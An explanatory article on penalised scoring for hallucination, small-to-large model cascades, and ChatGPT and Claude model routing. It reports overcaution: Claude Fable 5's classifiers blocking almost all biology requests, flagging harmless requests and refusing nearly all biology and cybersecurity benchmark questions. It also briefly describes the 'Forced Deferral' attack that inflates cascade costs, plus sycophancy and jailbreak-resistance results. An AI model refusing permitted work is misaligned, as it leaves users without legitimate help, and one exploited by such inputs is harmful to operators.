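For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2, which is the penalty for t = 2/3.) If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. With a 70% chance, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should decline. At exactly 75%, answering and declining have the same expected score. This is Chow's rule with a maximum error probability of 1 − t.

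In the invented example of 100 questions, answering everything gives 80 right and 20 wrong answers, for a score of 80 − 60 = 20. Declining the least certain group leaves 62 right and 8 wrong, for a score of 62 − 24 = 38. Ordinary accuracy falls from 80% to 62%.

Some school and university entrance exams have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the main benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question, which they call an "open rubric". If the penalty is hidden, a model that is 60% sure of its answer has no basis for deciding whether to give it. Stating the penalty also lets evaluators test whether the model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises.

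They used the two-answer check to see which scoring system would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations. Under ordinary scoring, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models they tested: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With open rubrics, it raised all four models' scores at every penalty. The zero-penalty result is less informative because, in that case, the researchers replaced abstention with a step that picked the better of the two answers.

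The models declined more questions as the stated penalty rose, but still too few. Without the two-answer check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

The mathematics shows that ordinary scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge a practical problem with open rubrics, which is that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. The threshold t should depend on the request, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about the weight limit of a lift. A chatbot therefore has to infer t from the request or use a value its developer chose.

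### Questions that have no answer

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable. More knowledge does not help with these, and a model has to recognise the fault in the question.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets to test this ability in 20 leading models. Some of the questions have no known answer. Others omit necessary details, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or require information newer than the model's training data. For example, a model asked what year France sold Alaska to the United States should reply that France never owned it.

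Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step before answering made them 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which reasoning models receive the most training.

The scoring argument suggests a possible cause. If every problem used in reasoning training has a solution, and only the right solution earns a reward, the model never gains by pointing out that a problem is unsolvable. *AbstentionBench* measured the decline but does not establish this explanation. A later study, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), is consistent with it. The study found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. If so, a probe could use this information, and further training might teach the model to act on it. The study also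 proposes a method that improves abstention.

### What a hallucination rate measures

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, tests a different ability. Its questions ask for facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering, so a model usually declines because it lacks the knowledge and not because the question is faulty. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

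wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator is every question the model did not answer correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one. This differs from selective risk, which is the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

The benchmark's main result, the net score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It corresponds to a penalty of 1, or t = 0.5. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, and Artificial Analysis put that of Opus 5.5 at 50% in its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The other figures in this table follow from the definitions, and the last column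 applies the penalty for t = 0.75:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score at a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 45 |

(The last column uses unrounded values.) Accuracy alone ranks the three models in the reverse order of net score. At a penalty of 3, Carbon's lead becomes very large, although the models might have declined more questions if they had been told of that penalty. If partial answers count as abstentions, about 24% of Fable 5.1's answers were wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's.

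A model can have a low hallucination rate and still know very little. One that declined every question would have a rate of 0% but would be useless. In October, another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so its accuracy could not have been much above 48%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate as 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters.

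A model can also have a higher hallucination rate than another but give fewer wrong answers. In the benchmark's first results, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported 39% accuracy and a 64% hallucination rate for Grok 4, which amounts to 39 wrong answers per 100 questions. Fable 5.1 had a 69% hallucination rate but gave 22 wrong answers per 100, on a later version of the test from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy.

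The figure for November 2026 also has to be read alongside the model's accuracy. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort. That rate would mean about 18 wrong answers per 100 questions if the model's accuracy were 70%, and about 30 if it were 50%.

Net scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led mainly because of its accuracy. A year later, Carbon took first place with fewer right answers than its closest rivals but far fewer wrong ones.

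A model that knows less but declines reliably can still be useful if something else can handle the questions it declines. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit systems with external tools because they can hand off questions they are unsure of. The system can run a web search when the model answers "I don't know", but it would send a confident wrong answer straight to the user.

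## Cascades that pass hard questions from a small language model to a large one

When a small language model can't answer a question, a larger one may answer it easily. A cascade passes such questions to the larger model instead of replying "I don't know". Operators use cascades mainly to save money. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) lists May 2026 prices of $0.10 per million output tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and $10 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

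In a two-model cascade, the small model answers first, and the system computes a confidence score for that answer, often from the probabilities of its tokens. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system returns the small model's answer. Otherwise, it sends the question to the large model and returns that model's answer.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per question and answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The system defers the 300 questions with the lowest-confidence answers, including 150 of the 200 errors, to a large model that costs 20 units per question. The small model was right on 650 of the 700 questions it keeps, and the large model answers 210 of the 300 deferred questions correctly, so the cascade gets 860 right. The small model costs 1,000 units in total and the large one costs 6,000.

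| Arrangement | Right answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 800 | 1,000 |
| Cascade that defers 300 questions at random | 830 | 7,000 |
| Cascade that defers the 300 least confident answers | 860 | 7,000 |
| Large model alone | 900 | 20,000 |

The large model is right on 90% of all the questions but on only 70% of the deferred ones, because many questions that are hard for the small model are hard for the large one too. A formula in Zellinger and Thomson (2025), *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, measures how much this overlap reduces the benefit of deferring by confidence. A random 300 questions would include 60 that the small model gets wrong and 30 that the large model gets wrong. The 300 on which the small model is least confident include 150 that it gets wrong and 90 that the large model gets wrong. Deferring by confidence therefore replaces 90 more of the small model's wrong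 answers but adds 60 more wrong answers from the large model, so it gives 30 more right answers than the 830 from random deferral.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rescue Routing*, call a deferral a "rescue" if the large model corrects a wrong answer and a "harm" if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The cascade's net gain of 60 right answers over the small model's 800 could come from 75 rescues and 15 harms. Then the other 210 deferrals, 70% of the total, would cost money without changing whether the answer was right. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of deferrals, the best policy is to defer the questions for which the probability of a rescue exceeds the probability of a harm by the most. A cascade that deferred only rescues could be more accurate than the large model alone, because it would keep the small model's right answers to questions that the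 large model gets wrong.

### When the small model's confidence is enough

A confidence threshold uses only the small model's chance of being right. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule, which is to defer when

P(large model is right) − P(small model is right) > c,

where c is the cost of calling the large model, measured in errors. This is the rule for learning to defer, with the large model in the expert's place.

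They then worked out that the simpler threshold does just as well if ranking questions by the small model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by that chance minus the large model's. The simplest case is a large model that is equally accurate on every question, because the questions on which the small model is weakest then gain most from deferral.

The two orders can differ when some questions are hard for both models. In this invented example, each group has 100 questions:

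| Questions | Small model right | Large model right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 | 97 | 2 |
| Medium | 70 | 92 | 22 |
| Very hard | 30 | 36 | 6 |

If the operator can defer only 100questions, a confidence threshold defers the very hard ones and gains 6 right answers. Deferring the medium questions instead would gain 22. No single threshold can defer the medium group without also deferring the very hard group, but a rule that learned the average gain at each level of confidence could. CoDoC similarly learns where clinicians do better than a diagnostic model.

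Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which the small model's confidence is a poor guide to when to defer, including specialist large models and noisy data. A specialist model is excellent on some kinds of input and close to chance on the rest. If a small general model is unsure about a chemistry question, passing it to a large model that is reliable only on law would probably make the answer worse. With noisy data, the recorded answers to some questions may be random. Both models then score at chance on those questions, so passing them to the large model because the small one is unsure doesn't improve accuracy.

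The third situation is distribution shift, which can cause the cascade to keep questions with the small model that the large model would have answered correctly. Jitkrittum and colleagues focus on a shift where some classes are rarer in training than in use.

Their remedy is to train a separate model to predict the gain from deferral. It learns from questions that both models have answered, but in use it takes only the small model's output, so the system can decide whether to call the large model without running it first. These learned rules did significantly better than confidence in all three situations. They may add little when the small model accurately estimates its chance of being right and the large model is close to the best possible.

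### How much eight models gained from cascading

Bouchard tested cascades built from eight models, most of them from 2024, on five benchmarks and compared nine scores for deciding when to pass a question on. Five scores came directly from token probabilities. Two came from simple statistical models that predict whether the current answer is right, and two from models that predict the gain from passing the question on, as Jitkrittum and colleagues recommend.

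For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard used half the questions to find the most accurate affordable choice of models and thresholds, then measured its accuracy on the other half. The budgets ran from the average cost of the cheapest model to that of the most accurate one. Bouchard repeated this with 50 random splits of the questions and averaged the results. The ranges in the last two columns cover the nine scores, in percentage points:

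| Benchmark | Accuracy of cheapest model | Accuracy of best model | Gain from a two-model cascade | Further change if a third model is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 55.4% | 84.3% | 2.3 to 3.9 | −1.0 to +0.3 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 57.9% | 83.0% | 5.3 to 7.2 | −0.5 to +0.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 14.5% | 81.8% | 2.1 to 3.5 | −1.5 to −0.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 4.4% | 38.2% | 6.2 to 8.2 | −2.2 to 0.0 |
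| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.9% | 70.0% | 4.7 to 7.3 | −0.2 to 0.0 |

Two-model cascades improved accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 points over the best single model that fit the same budget. Some of that gain does not depend on the confidence score. In the 1,000-question example, the small model is the only single model that fits a budget of 7,000. By Bouchard's measure, the cascade would therefore gain 6 points, but using the rest of the budget to send randomly chosen questions to the large model would provide 3 of them.

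The scores that predict the gain from deferral gave the best two-model result on three of the five benchmarks, but they beat the best other score by less than 0.7 points. This is a small improvement given the strong theoretical case for them. One likely reason is that rescues and harms are harder to predict than errors from the limited information in a small model's output.

### Where to put the thresholds

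A cascade with three models has two thresholds, and the operator has to divide one budget between them. Bouchard proved that at the best setting, the expected gain in accuracy divided by the expected extra cost is the same at both thresholds, when calculated for questions whose scores are right at each threshold.

Suppose that passing a borderline question from the first model to the second adds 0.1 right answers on average and costs 5, counting the chance that it goes on to the third model. Passing a borderline question from the second model to the third adds 0.2 right answers and costs 20. Passing on borderline questions then gains 0.02 right answers per unit of cost at the first threshold and 0.01 at the second. The operator can raise accuracy at the same total cost by sending on four more questions at the first threshold, which costs 20 and gains 0.4 right answers, and one fewer at the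 second, which saves 20 and loses 0.2. The operator can repeat such swaps until the two ratios are equal.

A search based on this principle came within 0.12 percentage points of the accuracy Bouchard got by trying every combination of thresholds. With two models there is a single threshold, and under the condition, the cascade keeps deferring questions to the large model until the next question's expected gain is no longer worth its cost.

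### Why a good confidence score may not help

Bouchard also derived a formula for the advantage of deferring by confidence over deferring at random. For two models, the advantage averaged over all deferral rates from 0% to 100% is

a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − ½).

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the small and large models. A₁ and A₂ are AUROCs that measure how well the small model's confidence predicts whether each model answers correctly, with A₁ for the small model and A₂ for the large one. A high A₁ helps because the cascade then defers the small model's errors, but a high A₂ hurts because the large model also gets the deferred questions wrong more often.

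In the 1,000-question example, a₁ is 0.8 and a₂ is 0.9. If the confidence score has only two levels, one for the 700 kept answers and one for the 300 deferred ones, A₁ is about 0.78 and A₂ about 0.83. The average advantage is then 0.16 × 0.28 − 0.09 × 0.33, or about 1.5 percentage points. The earlier totals give the same result. Deferring by confidence beats random deferral by 3 points when the system defers 300 questions, and this advantage shrinks steadily to zero as the number deferred approaches 0 or 1,000, so it averages 1.5 points.

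In this example, the small model's confidence predicts the large model's errors better than it predicts the small model's. The cascade still benefits because the large model makes fewer errors, so its term has a smaller weight.

The same formula explains why a third model rarely helped. Allowing three, four or five models did not raise average accuracy in 118 of Bouchard's 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. This is partly due to overfitting, since a longer cascade has more settings that can fit chance patterns in the questions used to choose them. But even when Bouchard chose and tested the settings on the same questions, so that overfitting could not lower the measured accuracy, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

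To find the remaining cause, Bouchard replaced the real confidence scores with simulated ones. The real scores predicted the first model's errors with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80. When the simulated scores had an AUROC of 0.9 and depended only on whether the current model was right, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks. Bouchard then kept the AUROC at 0.9 but made the scores depend partly on how many of the other models had got the question wrong, and the gain from a third model disappeared. On MATH, the first model's score became better at predicting whether the later models' answers were right, with its AUROC rising from 0.67 to 0.93, and deferring by that score became 1.1 points worse than deferring at random.

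A score can therefore be excellent at predicting the small model's errors and still be useless for a cascade, if the questions it flags are also hard for the large model. Bouchard tested one set of models on tasks with clear right answers, and other combinations of models might share fewer errors.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives evidence of heavy overlap between the errors of cheaper and more expensive models that grade other models' work. It compares language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much. When a decision model called Jev made one of its most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

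Rao and Callison-Burch found that cascades from a decision model to a language model cut costs but beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the thresholds using the correct verdicts. More expensive language models also made the same errors. Some of this overlap may come from the human grades used as the standard. If the graders followed conventions missing from the written instructions, every model would appear to make the same mistakes.

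### Agreement between small models

In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025) used agreement among several small models to decide when to call the large one, because token probabilities work poorly for long answers and are not always available. The small models answer the same question, and a program measures how similar their answers are in meaning. If the answers are similar enough, the system returns the one closest to the others. Otherwise, it calls the large model.

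The cascades had a budget of 40% of the computation that a large model, Llama 3.1 70B, would need to answer every question. The best combination of small models scored 84.3% on a reading comprehension test, compared with 82.7% for the large model alone. It also matched the large model at translating French into English and came close to it at summarising news.

Agreement-based deferral did worse on TriviaQA, where the models had to recall facts without a text to consult. It scored 75.0%, compared with 77.6% for a cascade that used token probabilities and 80.7% for the large model. Agreement also misses errors that the models share.

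Both methods wait for complete answers before deciding. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes a rule that lets a small model hand over to a stronger one partway through an answer that is probably wrong, instead of finishing it.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that derives a threshold from a target error rate. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) applies it to each model in a cascade. Each model produces a prediction set, a list of answers that should include the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. If the list contains exactly one answer, the system returns it. Otherwise, it passes the question to the next model.

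To make the list, the system gives the model the same multiple-choice question 16 times. Each option's score is the share of the 16 replies that gave a different answer, so a low score means the model chose that option often. In an example from Dou and colleagues, ten replies are A, four are B, one is C and one is D. The scores are 6/16 = 0.375 for A, 0.75 for B and about 0.94 for C and D. With a threshold of 0.50, only A is on the list, so the system accepts it. With a threshold of 0.80, both A and B are on the list, so the system defers.

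The operator sets the threshold using calibration questions with known answers. With 99 questions and a target of 90%, the operator computes the correct option's score on each question, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the threshold. A target of 95% would use the 95th score, which is at least as high, so the lists would tend to be longer and the system would usually defer more.

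The method works because the score of a new question's correct option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, provided the question comes from the same source as the 99 calibration questions. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the correct option on the list. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or its confidence is uncalibrated, although a weak model produces longer lists.

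The argument requires new questions to resemble the calibration questions. Suppose an operator calibrates the system on school science questions and users then ask about medicine. If the model finds the medical questions harder, it will choose the correct options less often, so those options will have higher scores and more than 10% of them will exceed the threshold. The lists will be too short, and the system will accept wrong answers more often than the target allows. Dou and colleagues split each benchmark at random into calibration and test questions, so their experiments met the requirement by design. They say a system facing different data would need recalibration while in use.

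### What the guarantee covers

Each model in a cascade can miss the right answer, so the misses add up. If each of K models misses it on at most a share α of questions, the cascade accepts a wrong one-answer list on at most K × α of questions. For two models with a 5% limit each, that is 10%. Dou and colleagues show that the limit falls to α if each model's lists are as reliable on the questions it accepts as they are overall, but conformal prediction does not guarantee this.

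The guarantee is also an average over all questions, including those the model defers. Suppose a model with a 10% limit receives 1,000 questions and accepts 200 of them. It may miss the right answer 100 times, and in the worst case all 100 misses would be among the 200 accepted answers, making half of them wrong. The guarantee does not apply to any particular subject or group of users either.

Some operators will care more about the error rate among accepted answers. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) controls this rate directly, using an earlier procedure by Jung and colleagues. The procedure takes a possible confidence threshold, counts the wrong answers among the calibration answers above it, and allows for sampling error. If 6 of 300 answers above the threshold are wrong, the observed error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be about 4%. The threshold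 is therefore acceptable if the limit is 5% but not if it is 3%. This procedure also assumes that the calibration questions resemble those in use.

In a test with two Llama models on eight benchmarks, Dou and colleagues set the error limit for each model at 10%. The final list missed the right answer on 0% to 13% of questions, within the 20% that the theory allows for two models. On two of the hardest benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the small model's typical list contained every option, so it deferred every question. The final lists had no misses on these two benchmarks, which suggests that the large model's lists were also very long, since a list of all the options always includes the right one. When the last model's list has several answers, the system returns the most frequent one without a guarantee.

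Dou and colleagues also compared their method with simpler cascades on 72 combinations of benchmark and model family, and theirs was more accurate on 49. They used the test results to pick the best settings for both methods, so the comparison does not show which would do better for an operator who has to fix the settings in advance.

### When a single large model is better value

A cascade runs the small model on every question, so it is cheaper than the large model alone only if the share of questions the small model keeps is greater than its cost divided by the large model's. In the 1,000-question example, this break-even share is 1/20, or 5%. In the experiments by Dou and colleagues, it was 37%, because the large model cost only 2.7 times as much as the small one. On MMLU, the small Llama model kept 31% of questions, so the cascade cost 2.86 times as much per question as the small model,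 compared with 2.70 times for the large model alone. The cascade's accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 74.8% for the large model.

Even a cascade that saves money may not be worthwhile if mistakes are expensive. In the 1,000-question example, replacing the small model with the cascade adds 60 right answers for the cost of 6,000 small-model calls, or 100 calls per answer. Replacing the cascade with the large model adds another 40 for the cost of 13,000 calls, or 325 per answer. The cascade is therefore the best of the three only when a mistake costs between 100 and 325 times as much as a small-model call. If a call costs a hundredth of a cent, that range is 1 to 3.25 cents. An operator whose mistakes cost more could defer more questions to the large model, but a cascade that defers nearly everything costs more than the large model alone.

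Zellinger and Thomson found a similarly low limit in practice. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, they compared a large reasoning model, Qwen3 235B, with cascades that tried a faster model first. If waiting cost nothing, the large model alone was generally the better choice once a mistake cost more than $0.10. If waiting cost $10 a minute, that limit rose to $1,000, because the cascades' first model answered faster. They estimate the cost of a mistaken medical diagnosis at a few hundred dollars, based on malpractice payments, and conclude that most organisations automating skilled work should use the most powerful model available.

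One exception was a cascade with Llama 3.1 405B as the first model, which beat the large model alone in most scenarios, including some in which a mistake cost $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but it was better at judging whether its own answers were right. An operator should therefore choose the first model partly for the quality of its confidence score. The test used only 250 problems. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers, which could have made its self-assessment look better than it was, although Zellinger and Thomson expect that effect to be small.

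Wu and colleagues point out that an ordinary cascade calls the large model for a hard question even when that model has already answered a similar one. They had the large model write down a general method for each question it received, and added the methods for similar questions to the small model's prompt. This reduced calls to the large model by up to 48%. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can raise a cascade's costs by crafting inputs that lower the small model's confidence, which forces the cascade to call the large model.

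### When a second model makes answers worse

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested cascades that look for five types of error in text written by language models. The most accurate decision model judged each text first and deferred its least confident verdicts to weaker decision models, the reverse of the usual order. This can help if the weaker models are right on items that the strongest one misjudges.

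It did help on three types of error: false facts, invented facts, and claims that a supplied source did not support. Accuracy, averaged over texts with and without the error, rose by 1.9 to 3.3 points. The best results came from deferring 20% to 30% of the texts, and deferring more eventually reduced accuracy. The researchers chose these rates on the test texts, but choosing them on separate texts reduced the gains by at most about half a point.

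On logical contradictions, Liu and colleagues' cascade was less accurate than the strongest model alone at every deferral rate they tried, from 10% to 50%. On failures to follow instructions, it gained at most 0.7 points, which could have been chance. The decision models' errors overlapped most on logical contradictions, so the second model was often wrong where the first one was. A stronger second model might have done better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which they did not include in their cascades, was 3.9 points more accurate than the best decision model on this type of error. An operator who had tested the cascade only on factual errors would have missed this loss of accuracy.

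Passing an input to another model doesn't help if the input itself is ambiguous, such as a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9. But a small model can be just as uncertain about a digit that a better model would read easily. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) presents a way to distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty when the training data contain several people's labels for each input.

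Suppose a model gives equal probability to 4 and 9 for a group of digits, and two people have labelled each digit. If the digits are ambiguous, the two people will disagree on about half of them. If they almost always agree, the digits are clear and the model has failed to learn the difference. The system can learn from such patterns how much of the small model's uncertainty a better model could remove. The small model answers when its total uncertainty is low. The system passes the question to the large model when the removable uncertainty is high, and abstains when the remaining uncertainty is high. The method works best when the two kinds of uncertainty are not correlated, and brings little benefit when the ambiguous inputs are mostly also the ones the small model has learned badly.

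## ChatGPT and Claude switching to another model during a conversation

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave ChatGPT a router instead of a cascade, so that harder questions would go straight to a slower, more capable model. Anthropic's Claude has switched models mid-conversation since June 2026 because its strongest model is dangerously capable in some subjects.

### How the GPT-5 router chose a model

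According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), ChatGPT's router chose mainly between gpt-5-main, a fast model that answered most questions, and gpt-5-thinking, a slower model that reasoned through harder ones before replying. It based the choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer would need tools, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of each model took over.

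OpenAI continuously trained the router on data from real use. The card lists three signals: when users switched models themselves, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct. If someone gets a quick answer and then switches to the reasoning model, for example, the router probably picked the wrong model. The method resembles learning to defer, but only the third signal measures errors. The other two measure satisfaction, and a user may prefer a quick answer with an unnoticed mistake to a correct one that takes two minutes.

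The choice of model affected accuracy. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly and 40% wrongly, while gpt-5-main answered 46% correctly and 47% wrongly. OpenAI presented the router as temporary and planned to combine the two models' abilities in a single model.

### Why most users lost the router

In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on a report in WIRED, puts the number of affected users in the hundreds of millions. After the change, these users got GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast and cheap model, unless they selected a reasoning model. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router.

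The router had greatly increased the use of reasoning models. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that their use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. If the free-user figures were shares of requests, and a reasoning answer cost ten times as much as a fast one, this change would have raised the average cost of a free request by about half.

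The Decoder names that cost as one likely reason for the removal. An unnamed source gave another, saying the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI's explanation was that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. None of these reasons implies that the router misjudged which questions were hard. Users may not have wanted to wait for the model it chose.

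By the end of October 2026, most users chose how much ChatGPT should think. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider with settings from Instant to Extra High. When a paying user selects GPT-6, every setting uses the same model, GPT-6 Sol. Free and Go users have a simpler "Think" option, which uses the same model as their default, GPT-5.6 Luna. Business subscribers have a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking automatically while Instant is selected. OpenAI has therefore come close to its original plan of a single model, but users now make much of the decision that the router was built to make.

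### Moving distressed users to another model

OpenAI soon gave the router a second task. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, it announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which the system detects signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. A router that looked only for complexity could leave such a conversation with the fast model, because a message may be easy to understand even when it is hard to answer well.

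OpenAI was testing the system by the end of the month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the change after "strong reactions" from users of GPT-4o, an older model, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. It decided separately for each message, so a conversation could return to the original model afterwards.

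In its announcement, OpenAI cited the general behaviour of reasoning models, arguing that they follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to trick into breaking them. Results in the GPT-5 system card support the second point. When testers used known tricks to request violent content, gpt-5-thinking avoided an unsafe answer 99.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% for gpt-5-main. But someone in distress is usually not trying to trick the model, so these results are weak evidence of which model would help that person more.

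The same card reports a more relevant measure, sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. A sycophantic model might endorse a distressed person's worst beliefs. On OpenAI's test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040. Moving a user from GPT-4o to either GPT-5 model should therefore have reduced sycophancy considerably, while moving one from the fast GPT-5 model to the reasoning model would have made much less difference. According to the card, emotional distress is hard to measure, partly because it appears in few conversations.

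The September announcement included no figures on how people fared after a switch. OpenAI could estimate this by comparing outcomes for messages that scored just above the threshold with outcomes for those just below it, as Palomba and colleagues proposed for other deferral systems. It would need to measure whether the reply helped, ideally after the conversation as well as during it.

Users had two grounds for objecting to the switches. The system overrode their choice of model, and, according to Turley's statement, ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". A user who did not suspect a switch had no reason to ask, and might have thought a sudden change of tone meant that the model they knew had changed. OpenAI could reasonably argue that an opt-out would let the users most at risk turn off the protection, and that a prominent alert could upset an already distressed user. Those arguments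 are weaker against a small label on the reply naming the model.

This protection depended on the router, so the December rollback also ended it for free and Go users. According to The Decoder, OpenAI justified the loss by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety benchmarks. Routing is unnecessary if the default model handles distress as well as the model that would replace it, but an improvement over earlier fast models would not show that. The October 2026 help page on ChatGPT's models does not mention safety routing, so it leaves unclear whether paying users still have it.

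### Why Claude Fable 5 hands over requests

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that send some requests, such as those about hacking, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers do this because Fable 5 might be good enough at the task to be dangerous, whereas a radiologist takes over a scan because the AI might get it wrong. Like the other systems, this one has a trigger, a threshold and a fallback. Anthropic published figures on how often it interrupts users.

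Anthropic's launch announcement gave a biological example of the danger. Researchers asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the way a simple virus used in gene therapy assembles its outer shell. Models of Fable 5's class had no training for the task but outperformed specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic also sells vetted organisations a version of the model called Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards.

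The launch classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they check everything the model reads, not just the user's message, so a web page or an attached file can cause a switch.

Anthropic set the threshold low on purpose. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It also argues that harmless and harmful biology often look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen.

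Under Chow's rule, a better fallback justifies a lower threshold for switching models, and therefore more false alarms, because each false alarm does less harm. Suppose that letting Fable 5 answer a dangerous request is a million times as bad as giving a harmless user an answer from Opus 4.8, and that Opus 4.8's answer to a dangerous request does no harm. Fable 5 should then hand over any request with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. If the only alternative were a refusal, and users minded that ten times as much, the threshold would rise to one in 100,000.

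### How often Fable 5 fell back

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people who never ask about biology or security and people who ask about little else. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that various users had harmless requests flagged and some sessions stopped mid-task.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers found much higher fallback rates on some benchmarks. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI, another evaluation company, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. Benchmarks contain more advanced science than ordinary conversations do, so these rates are consistent with Anthropic's figure.

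Vals AI scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure:

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

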